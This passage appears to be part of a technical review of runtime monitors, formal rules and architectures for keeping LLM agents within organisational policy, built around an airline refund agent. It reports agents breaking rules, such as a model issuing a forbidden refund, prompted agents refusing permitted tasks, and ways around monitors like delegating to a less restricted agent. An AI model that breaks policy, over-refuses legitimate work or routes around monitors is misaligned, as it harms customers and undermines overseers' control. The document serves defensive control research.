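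ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold at once. This catches direct contradictions but not every bad combination. If somebody added a rule banning the verification tool, R1 and the ban could still both hold in a run with no refunds. The test would pass even though the airline could never issue a refund. Adding "at least one refund is possible" to the conditions would expose the problem.

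Xiao and colleagues tested the supervisor with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, using 40 tasks in each of seven fields. The tasks include both requests that the procedures allow and requests that they forbid.

| Setup | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
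| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the model refuse many requests it should have granted. The prompted model completed 87% of allowed tasks when the procedure had one or two conditions, but only 18% when it had ten or more. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task.

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while prompting blocked only 45%. But the share of allowed tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%. The monitor can keep a weak agent within the rules without improving its ability to complete allowed tasks.

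The benchmark was a favourable setting because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions that translates easily into contracts, while most companies have their procedures only in prose. The contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to rules that their library lacked. Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

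The response to a violation also affects the results. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared two responses across seven models. The milder one blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five models. The stricter one ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four models, worse than no enforcement, because the agents had no chance to recover.

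### Steering the model while it writes

A monitor like ContrAgent waits for a finished call and then accepts or rejects it. Agent-C works inside the process that generates the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules.
3. If one could, the call goes ahead.
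4. If none could, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate an alternative.

Step 4 requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell models as a service usually don't provide. Without them, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. In either case, after a set number of failures, Agent-C gives up and records an error that the model can read at its next attempt.

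Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, using 115 retail tasks and all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 that the Princeton team left out because of errors. The figures below are for the airline tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed every rule.

| Model | Rules kept without Agent-C | Rules kept with Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
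|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Agent-C can't produce a call that its rules forbid, so the 100% scores mainly confirm that the program works as designed. They don't show that the formal rules capture everything in the airline's written policy. The completion rates are more informative, since strict rules could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. These rates roughly doubled for the small model but rose by less than one task in 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec's completion rate was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's.

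The benefit was clearer when customers had bad intentions. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue that refund, although its prompt contained the rule against it. The model carried out the harmful request in five retail tasks and two airline tasks without Agent-C, and in none with it.

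With the checks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks, compared with 333 seconds without any guard. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. They also give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main empirical claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

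### Checking the workflow before deployment

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy that depends on earlier steps can be enforced only at runtime, which is true for an agent that chooses its own path. But many developers fix the possible paths in advance as a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow is a permitted transition. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such graphs before the agent runs. The tool extracts the graph from programs written in four common frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and combines it with the automaton of each rule.

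Suppose the airline's graph leads from the booking lookup to a routing step, then to the identity check and the payment. A developer later adds a shortcut from the routing step straight to the payment for frequent flyers. The tool would search all reachable pairs of a node and an automaton state:

1. It starts at (lookup, waiting) and moves on to (routing, waiting).
2. Along the original arrow, it reaches (identity check, cleared) and then (payment, cleared).
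3. Along the shortcut, it reaches (payment, violated) and reports the path that led there.

Testers might miss this fault if no frequent flyer appears in their test cases, but the search always finds it and visits at most as many pairs as the number of nodes times the number of states.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects such as a dead end, and ten lacked a human review step that the policy required. The researchers deliberately included typical mistakes, so these figures don't measure how common such faults are in practice. More usefully, the search found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

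All 15 of their test policies fit the tool's rule language, but the same team wrote both. The language has no operators for the past. This affects the policy for software releases, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires the approval to come after the release. Written the same way, R1 would let the agent pay first and verify later. If the agent paid only once and never verified, the automaton would not reach its violating state, because that requires a second payment. The language also can't negate a step inside "until", so the airline would need a workaround, such as a tag on every step that isn't a refund.

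A graph also shows only that a run includes the identity check, not that the customer passes it. The search treats every arrow as usable, so it may report paths that could never occur.

The method is of little use for the refund agent as described so far, because the model in its loop can call any of the four tools at any time. A graph of that loop would have an arrow from the model to the payment from the start, so the search would always report a possible breach of R1, which the airline already knew about. An agent that plans during the run, or adds new agents to its team, leaves even less to check in advance. The airline would have to repeat the check after each change or rely on a runtime monitor.

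### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

The rules so far restrict what an agent may do. Organisations also impose duties that arise because an agent did something permitted. Deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation, treats both. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply it to agents in a prototype called AgenticRei. Their example of a bank's payment agent combines four kinds of rule:

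- **Prohibition:** the agent may not make high-value payments by itself.
- **Permission:** it may make one if the treasury has approved it.
- **Obligation:** after an approved payment, it must file a report with the financial regulator within 15 days.
- **Dispensation:** it need not file the report if the law exempts the recipient.

A further rule gives the permission priority over the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues argue that engines such as Cedar and Rego can't express policies of this kind, but Cedar can express the exception itself, since R2 lifts a ban when staff have approved a refund. AgenticRei makes the priority a separate, named rule, so a bank can log which rule prevailed and control who may change the priority. Neither Cedar nor Rego has a built-in way to express duties.

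When AgenticRei permits a payment, it registers the duty before the agent receives the result, and it raises an alarm if its deadline passes. Decisions took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and the paper gives worked examples but does not test whether agents fulfil their duties more often.

### Duties that a monitor cannot enforce

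*VIGIL* (2026), another runtime monitor, uses three patterns from software verification. Absence means that something must never happen, precedence means that one step must come before another, and response means that one step must be followed by another. A monitor can prevent violations of the first two by blocking a call, but when an agent fails to take a required follow-up step, there is no call to block.

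None of these systems can force an agent to take a required action. ContrAgent reminds the agent, AgenticRei tracks the deadline, and Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends. If the action is required immediately, ContrAgent can reject every other action, but the agent can still stop working. Other monitors estimate during a run how likely a later violation is, which gives a warning but doesn't make the agent take the missing step.

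The airline can often avoid relying on the agent. For example, it could program the payment tool to send a receipt with each refund. If only the agent can fulfil the duty, such as explaining an unusual deduction, the airline could turn the response rule into a precedence rule, under which the agent may not close the case until it has sent the explanation. A monitor can enforce that as it does R1. An agent that never tries to close the case would still leave the customer waiting, so the orchestrator also needs a time limit after which the case goes to staff.

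## Translating written requirements into formal rules

R1 and R2 are already close to code, but most organisations start from longer, vaguer texts. An airline may have several pages of refund policy written for human staff. It may also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The EU AI Act has articles on accuracy and human oversight. Somebody has to decide which sentences in these texts should become runtime rules, then write rules with the same meaning.

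### Deciding what belongs in a runtime rule

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, gives four reasons against compiling standards directly into runtime rules:

- **Standards are a different kind of text.** They describe how to manage an organisation and define no actions or rule language. A company can comply with one while its agent has no effective runtime checks.
- **Some requirements need judgement.** Approval limits translate fairly well, but fairness and proportionality depend on context, and a fixed rule would oversimplify them.
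- **Runtime safeguards make mistakes.** Existing ones are not accurate enough to rely on alone when the stakes are high.
- **Some problems need a different fix.** If an agent has far too much access, filtering its actions usually can't make it safe. The organisation should reduce the access.

The point about mistakes applies mainly to safeguards in which a model judges each action. A program that compares an amount with 500 does so correctly, although the rule itself may be wrong.

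Koch instead rewrites each requirement as a list of seven items: who acts, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person accountable. A requirement is a strong candidate for runtime enforcement if a program can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, the interruption is tolerable and reviewing the action afterward would be too late. Other requirements are handled through design-time constraints (such as withholding a tool), referral to a person, or assurance evidence such as logs and audits. Many requirements need more than one of these methods.

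Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" works well as a runtime rule because a program can look up the vendor before the order goes out. There is no precise test for whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

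### Sorting two articles of the EU AI Act

Koch works from ISO and NIST documents, but the method also works for laws. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy. Both apply to high-risk systems. A refund agent probably isn't one, but the airline could still use the articles as a guide.

| Requirement | Can a program check it before an action? | Where it belongs | For the refund agent |
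|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: people can override the system | Yes, once the airline decides which actions need a person | Runtime rule and human escalation | R2 |
| Article 14: people can stop the system | Yes | Design-time constraint and runtime rule | A switch outside the model that makes the engine deny every payment |
| Article 14: overseers understand the system's limits | No | Assurance evidence | Training records, and tests of whether staff notice planted errors |
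| Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy | No | Human decision, then assurance evidence | R3, with test results and monitoring |

Article 14 doesn't mention 500 dollars, and Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" as 99%. The airline has to choose both numbers when it translates the law into rules. This is a good reason for Koch's demand that every control have a named owner, who can explain the choice to an auditor.

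Koch has not tested the method and relies on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their full text. The criteria are rules of thumb, so two people could sort the same requirement differently.

### Having a language model write the rules

Once the airline has chosen the requirements to enforce at runtime, someone has to write them in a formal language. This is easy for two rules but slow for a long policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, automate the work:

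1. A program turns the descriptions of the agent's tools into a Cedar schema.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's prompt and the policy documents, and writes Cedar policies.
3. Cedar's own tools check these for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, conflicts, and policies that can never have any effect.
4. Another language model compares the policies with the original text.
5. The first model revises the policies in response to both kinds of feedback.

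Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up and change simulated medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and coded checks by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues put all 88 rules through the pipeline, had a model transcribe some further constraints from the hand-coded checks, and then replayed recorded runs against the resulting policies.

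None of the 300 runs with hand-coded checks broke any of the 23 rules those checks covered. The Cedar policies would still have blocked 167 of those runs (56%). Mondl and colleagues conclude that their Cedar policies cover more of the written text than the hand-coded checks do.

The result is good evidence of coverage but weak evidence that the rules are correct. In 86 of the 300 runs the agent tried to change a record, and the policies blocked 85 of them, although the tasks were ordinary requests, not attacks. A single rule banning all changes would have blocked all 86. Many of the blocks may be justified, because the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. But the study doesn't report how many of the blocked actions the written policy forbade.

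### A valid rule with the wrong meaning

A Cedar policy can be valid and still not do what the airline intended. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested for a similar problem in models' translations of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, from written descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A program checked whether each translation described the same puzzle as a reference version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best result, 34.2% correct, came from Google's Gemma 2 27B after the researchers trained it further on such translations.

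Many of the errors were less serious than these figures suggest. The models often added object types that the puzzles' definitions didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers did not count this as a mistake.

Newer models have exceeded both figures, which Dantas and colleagues still cite in their 2026 review as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models on about 60 problems each from the same benchmark. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 translated 93.2% correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 96.7%, which rose to 100% after automatic feedback. The older GPT-4.1-mini translated only 18.3% correctly on the first attempt, so an easier selection of problems probably doesn't explain the improvement.

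The descriptions of these puzzles are fairly complete, which is rare for refund policies. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the airline's problem. They gave GPT-6-Luna 200 access requirements in plain English, each with a schema, and asked it to write a Cedar policy for each one. In 132 cases (66%), the policy was valid and allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy. Real policy documents may be harder to translate, because the researchers generated the English requirements from structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit.

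### Common defects in extracted rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) records what goes wrong when a model extracts rules from a policy. Its compiler works on the customer-service policies of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The model can only choose conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", from a fixed list and attach them to tools. People write the list and the code for each condition once per field. The model reads the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that most readings agree on.

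For the airline policy, the five readings produced 79 candidate rules, of which 29 (37%) had a structural defect:

- **11 applied to every tool**, and the compiler couldn't narrow them down.
- **8 read an argument that the tool doesn't take**, so the rule could never work properly.
- **5 set a condition that nothing could satisfy**, such as authentication in a system with no tool for it.
- **5 required the customer's confirmation for harmless lookups**, such as checking a flight's status.

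The compiler repaired the unnecessary confirmations and rejected the other 24 candidates. It then merged duplicates and dropped rules without a majority, which left 10 rules. The retail policy went from 53 candidates to 5 rules. One retail candidate blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the lookup tools that perform the authentication, so without a repair the agent could not have helped any customer.

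The compiler finds these defects by comparing the names in each rule with the tools' descriptions and two tables that belong to the list of conditions, so it needs no solver or second model. Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler on a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could not work.

When the checked rules were enforced, a small agent based on Google's Gemma 4 broke far fewer rules, as measured against a separate handwritten set.

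| | Airline, without rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, without rules | Retail, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed with no rule broken | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that the customer confirm before a change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline agent running without the formal rules violated one in 36.8% of its calls, not 66.3%, and the rise in retail tasks completed without a violation almost disappears. The figures also cover only the encoded clauses. The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

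Some rules passed every structural check but were still wrong. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without rules had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

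Replay missed a subtler mistake. The airline policy doesn't allow customers to modify basic economy flights, so the compiler blocked the tool that updates flights for those bookings. But agents also use that tool to upgrade a customer's cabin without changing the flights, which another clause allows. In successful runs, the rules refused 72% of calls to the tool, mostly for other reasons, which was below the 90% threshold for replay to raise a flag.

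The researchers' handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing them with the compiled rules could not reveal it. The two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused. Another model reviewed a sample of refusals against the full policy, and the researchers found the error when they checked its objections against the transcripts.

### Finding a mistranslation of R2

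Suppose the finance department meant R2's 500-dollar limit to cover the total that one customer receives in a day, but the translator applied it to each refund. In Cedar, the two versions differ in one condition:

```
// As translated
when { context.amount_cents > 50000 }

// As intended
when {
  context.refunded_today_cents + context.amount_cents > 50000
}
```

Here `refunded_today_cents` is the amount the customer has already received that day, which the orchestrator takes from the payment records. Both versions are valid Cedar, but the translated one would let a customer with three claims collect 1,500 dollars in an afternoon without anyone approving it.

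**Test cases** expose the mistake only if they include more than one refund:

| Refunds without approval | Limit per refund | Limit per customer per day |
|---|---|---|
| 499 dollars | Pay | Pay |
| 501 dollars | Escalate | Escalate |
| 300 dollars, then 300 more on the same day | Pay both | Pay the first, escalate the second |
| 300 dollars today and 300 tomorrow | Pay both | Pay both |
| 300 dollars to each of two customers | Pay both | Pay both |

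A tester who thinks of R2 as a limit on single refunds would probably write only the tests with 499 and 501 dollars, which both versions pass. The last two rows don't distinguish the two versions either, but they would catch a total that never resets or one that mixes up customers. Someone who knows what the requirement was meant to do should fill in the expected results, because the model that wrote the rule would probably repeat any mistake it made in the rule.

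**A proof query** covers every possible amount at once. The airline asks the solver whether the policy ever allows an unapproved refund that would bring the customer's total for the day above 500 dollars. The solver finds a counterexample in the translated version, such as a 300-dollar refund to a customer who has already received 300 dollars that day, and proves that the intended version has none.

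The query works only if the schema includes the daily total. Vatsa and colleagues describe a similar problem in an app where band members may download their own band's album. If the schema records only that someone is a "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error because the schema doesn't connect people to bands. A reviewer has to notice that the schema is missing this information.

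The airline can also have a model translate R2 several times and use the solver to check whether the versions agree. If they differ, the counterexample shows which case needs a decision. A majority vote like the one in NOMOS would choose a version without asking anyone, but the most common reading might not be the intended one. If every version uses a limit per refund, which is likely given how R2 is worded, the solver will find no difference.

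The easiest way to resolve an ambiguous requirement is to ask the right person what it means. "Is the limit per refund?" may get a quick yes from someone who has never thought about repeated claims. A concrete case is harder to misread, such as "A customer has already received 300 dollars today. Should a second refund of 300 go to staff?" The answer can become a test case. It may also raise further questions, such as when the day begins for a customer in another time zone, or whether refunds paid by human staff count towards the total.

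### Checks that would miss this mistake

Replaying old conversations exposed the telecom error, but it would not help with R2, because replay detects rules that block legitimate work and the translated version of R2 allows too much.

Translating the rule back into English is another popular check. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model formalise a sentence, translate the result back into English and formalise that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper tests this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Under the full repair system, a separate model that compared the English texts found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning in rules that failed the solver's test as in rules that passed.

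The mistranslated R2 would probably pass, because its English version would be something like "refunds above 500 dollars need approval", which translates back into the same rule. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formal versions can agree with each other and both be wrong. The English version is still useful to show to the finance department, especially if it says that the 500-dollar limit applies to each refund separately.

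A second model could review the rule instead, as in the pipeline by Mondl and colleagues. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from such a reviewer, GPT-4.1-mini, by hand and agreed with 13. A stronger model would probably do better, but no reviewer can recover the daily limit from a sentence that doesn't mention it.

### Approving the meaning before writing the policy

In AutoCedar, a system built by Vatsa and colleagues, a reviewer settles what the requirements mean before a model writes the policy. A model first breaks the requirements into small conditions, and the reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each one, shown next to its source sentence. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the reviewer decides. A program then combines the approved conditions into limits on which requests the policy must allow and which it must not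 allow. After a model writes the policy, the solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy crosses a limit.

With this method, GPT-6-Luna matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19, the solver confirmed that the policy satisfied the approved limits, but the limits were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the limits only required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, who might catch more of these errors or approve conditions without reading them carefully.

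R2 would be a difficult case for AutoCedar. For a limit on how much can happen over time, AutoCedar's check on the individual condition confirms only that the condition names a counter and a threshold. It would not detect a counter that covered the wrong period or added up all customers' refunds. If the reviewer approved a limit on each refund, the solver would then prove that the policy enforces that limit.

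## Placing the checks in the system's architecture

To prevent a breach, the engine must evaluate a rule before the agent acts, but some rules depend on facts that exist only during or after the action. Besanson's SARC architecture gives each kind of rule a place in the agent's working loop. SARC stands for state (what the agent can observe), action space (what it can do), reward (what it tries to maximise) and constraints (which limits apply regardless).

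Constraints are separate from reward because a finite penalty can't replace a ban. Suppose a risky action gains *G*, but with probability ε it breaks a rule and costs *M* instead. An agent that maximises its expected reward prefers this action to doing nothing whenever

ε < *G* / (*G* + *M*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 999, the agent takes the risk if the chance of a violation is below 1 in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers this limit but never brings it to zero.

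### Constraints and their places in the loop

A SARC constraint has six parts. For R2, they could be:

```
source:           refund policy, clause on approvals
class:            escalation
predicate:        tool is pay_refund, amount > 500, no approval
operating point:  500 dollars, exact comparison
checked at:       pre-action gate
response:         hold, send to refund staff, deny after 10 minutes
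```

The operating point matters most when the predicate uses an uncertain score, such as an estimate of fraud. A stricter cut-off catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. In Besanson's example, a missed violation does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action. Blocking four more legitimate actions in every 100 is then worthwhile if it prevents more than four violations in every 10,000.

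The class determines what happens when a constraint fails. As in Bhardwaj's contracts, a hard constraint such as R1 allows no violations. Breaking a soft one has a stated cost, for instance a slower pace afterwards. An escalation constraint passes the decision to a person. Four enforcement points apply these classes:

| Enforcement point | When it runs | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
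| Pre-Action Gate | Before the tool call | Deny a refund without an identity check |
| Action-Time Monitor | While the tool is running | Interrupt a batch of refunds that exceeds its budget |
| Post-Action Auditor | After the action, before the next step | Slow down further refunds when the day's total is high |
| Escalation Router | When another check calls for a person | Send a 620-dollar refund to staff and record the answer |

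The gate should check hard constraints whenever the necessary facts are available at that point, because the auditor can prevent only the next action. A limit on accumulated cost may not be checkable until the tool is running.

### Getting an answer from a person in time

SARC gives every escalation constraint a reversibility window, the time during which people can still undo the action without growing costs. If nobody answers within the window, the system denies the action. If the gate is still holding a payment, there is nothing to undo, so the window is a deadline for answering. If a check flags a problem after the action, the window is the time left to undo it, such as an hour if the bank can recall a transfer for that long.

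Besanson models the reviewers as a queue. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each of *c* reviewers can handle an average of μ per hour. The average wait is

*W* = *P*_wait / (*c*μ − λ),

where *P*_wait is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Suppose the airline has two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average, the figures in Besanson's sample specification. Together they can handle 20 cases an hour.

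| Large refunds per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes |

This team starts missing the ten-minute window well before it runs out of capacity. Besanson's test is too lenient because it compares the window with the average wait. At 10 refunds an hour, the average wait is two minutes, but about 6% of cases would wait more than ten minutes before anyone opened them.

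The airline therefore has to choose R2's limit and its staffing together. Lowering the limit to 300 dollars would send more cases to the same two people. Telling the agent about the rules helps, because it then proposes fewer actions that need a decision. Denying actions that time out protects the airline's money, but a customer may then be refused 620 dollars they are owed because too few people were on shift.

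### From the EU AI Act to a check

Besanson uses the source field to trace an article of law to an obligation, then to a constraint and a runtime check. For a purchasing agent, Article 14 on human oversight becomes an escalation constraint, so any order of €50,000 or more waits for a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to answer. Article 15 becomes a hard security rule inside the purchasing tool and a soft rule that checks for drift after each action. Article 72, on monitoring systems after they reach the market, becomes a logging rule. Besanson also suggests patterns for the Act's categories of high-risk systems, such as escalating every decision to hire or dismiss someone.

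The first step on this path is legal interpretation, which no program performs. Somebody has to choose the €50,000 and the 600 seconds, just as somebody had to choose the airline's 500 dollars. Besanson accepts that a system can follow its specification perfectly and still break the law if the specification is based on a misreading of it.

### A synthetic test of SARC

Besanson evaluated SARC on a synthetic purchasing task, not on an agent at work in a company. Each simulation had 1,000 orders, and Besanson ran it with 50 seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random draws. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and purchasing was supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The simulated agent tried to spend as much as possible. The figures are averages per 1,000 orders:

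| Setup | Large orders without approval | Soft-limit overruns | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Rules in the workflow code | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy as code alone | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC and two simpler setups all had no hard violations, because each compared the amount with the limit before every order. The 89.5% drop in soft-limit overruns, from 937.1 to 98.8, comes from a response that slows spending after an overrun. The policy-as-code setup had no such response, and Besanson expects adding one to have a similar effect. The result is evidence for declaring a response for every rule, as SARC requires, but it offers little evidence on whether SARC's architecture is better than a well-configured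 policy engine.

The zero result also depends on perfect checks. In a second experiment, Besanson made the predicates miss some violations and the enforcement fail at random.

| Predicate misses | Enforcement fails | Hard violations per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 |

The remaining violations seem to depend on both faults in the checks and the number of opportunities for violations, although Besanson concludes that only the faults matter. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, about 14.5% of the 26.8 violations under auditing alone should get through. That is 3.9 violations, close to the 3.66 in the table. Doubling the number of large orders would presumably double the number of violations.

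Real faults are also less random than these. A predicate with a misspelled field name misses the same case every time.

### Microsoft's interception points and Amazon's gateway

Two large vendors have built products that put such checks around agents. Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of seven software packages, in April 2026. The toolkit's policy layer, the Agent Control Specification, followed on 2 June, according to Futurum's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (2026). Futurum also warns that a separate Agent Control Standard has the same initials. Microsoft's specification is in public preview and its details may still change (Microsoft, *Agent Control Specification*).

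The specification has eight interception points:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when input arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final output leaves the agent

At each point, the program that runs the agent, called the host, supplies a snapshot of everything the policy may need. Microsoft's software converts the snapshot into a common input format and passes it to a policy written in Rego or Cedar. The result is one of five decisions: allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Transform" means that the action continues with altered content, such as a reply with a card number removed. Microsoft shows the same policy file producing the same decision in a Python program and a Node program, so a company doesn't need to rewrite its rules for every agent framework.

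Amazon's AgentCore Policy has been generally available since 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway, which is a separate service between the agent and its tools, checks each request against Cedar policies before the tool receives it. In log-only mode, the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing (AWS, *Temporal policies*), so the airline could test R2 on real traffic before enforcing it.

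The gateway also accepts Dogwood, the language for conditions on earlier steps in a session. With Dogwood, the airline could write R1 without building its own record of identity checks. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on policy sets with these conditions, and that evaluation can take longer as the session's log grows.

| | Agent Control Specification | AgentCore Policy |
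|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | Can run in the agent's own process | At a gateway outside the agent's code |
| What it covers | Inputs, model calls, tool calls and replies | Tool requests that pass through the gateway |
| What applies the decision | The host | The gateway |
| What remembers earlier steps | The host | The session record with Dogwood, the orchestrator with plain Cedar |

Microsoft's design can also check what the agent tells a customer, while Amazon's is harder for the agent to interfere with. An airline could use a gateway for payments and interception points for replies. In Microsoft's design, R1 works only if the host includes the earlier identity check in the snapshot. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't connect individually permitted actions that together form a harmful sequence.

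### One refund request, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 620 dollars to a verified customer, and the airline uses Microsoft's design.

1. The host holds the tool call and gathers the facts. In simplified form, the policy's input is:

```
intervention_point: pre_tool_call
tool:               pay_refund
policy_target:      booking B71, amount 620 dollars
snapshot:           verified customer: C204 (verification tool)
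                    owner of B71: C204 (booking system)
                    approval: none (staff system)
```

2. The engine evaluates both rules. The verified customer owns the booking, so R1 permits the refund. R2 finds no approval, and the engine returns "escalate".
3. The host sends the case to staff and keeps the payment on hold. If no approver is available, it has to block the payment.
4. A staff member notices that the customer has already received 40 dollars and approves 580.
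5. The host submits the changed call to the engine again. SARC requires this whenever a person modifies an action, because people make mistakes too.
6. The engine finds an approval for 580 dollars and returns "allow". The host calls the payment tool.
7. After the payment, another check compares the amount paid with the amount approved before the result goes back to the model.

Cedar can't escalate, so an airline using Amazon's gateway would need the orchestrator to open a case with staff and resubmit the refund once they approved it.

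### What the block depends on

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies two classic security principles to agents. Complete mediation is Anderson's condition that every request goes through the monitor. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses any action that isn't explicitly permitted. Tallam argues, but does not formally prove, that the proposed architecture satisfies both.

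**Every action passes the check.** The first principle fails if an agent can get the same effect by a route that avoids the check. The airline can close the direct route to the payment system by giving the system's password only to the gateway. Delegation can open another route, because an agent that isn't allowed to pay large refunds might ask a second agent without that restriction to pay one. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. In SARC, the rules are passed along with the task, and each agent can use only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has.

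In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes to an effect, a run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one action that the monitor misses. This assumes that every action has the same independent chance of taking an uncovered route. That assumption often fails in practice, because an agent that uses only covered tools will never escape the monitor and an attacker who finds an uncovered tool will escape it every time.

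Microsoft's software denies an action if the policy engine fails or the configuration is faulty. In a Microsoft tutorial, the reader points a setting at a field that doesn't exist, and the software rejects the call. This protects only against faults the software can detect. If staff withdraw their approval for a payment but the host still supplies the old approval, the input looks normal and the payment goes ahead.

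Denial is also the wrong default for some tools. If an engine failure also blocked the tool that hands cases to staff, customers could neither get a refund nor reach a person. The airline needs a way to hand over cases that works without the engine.

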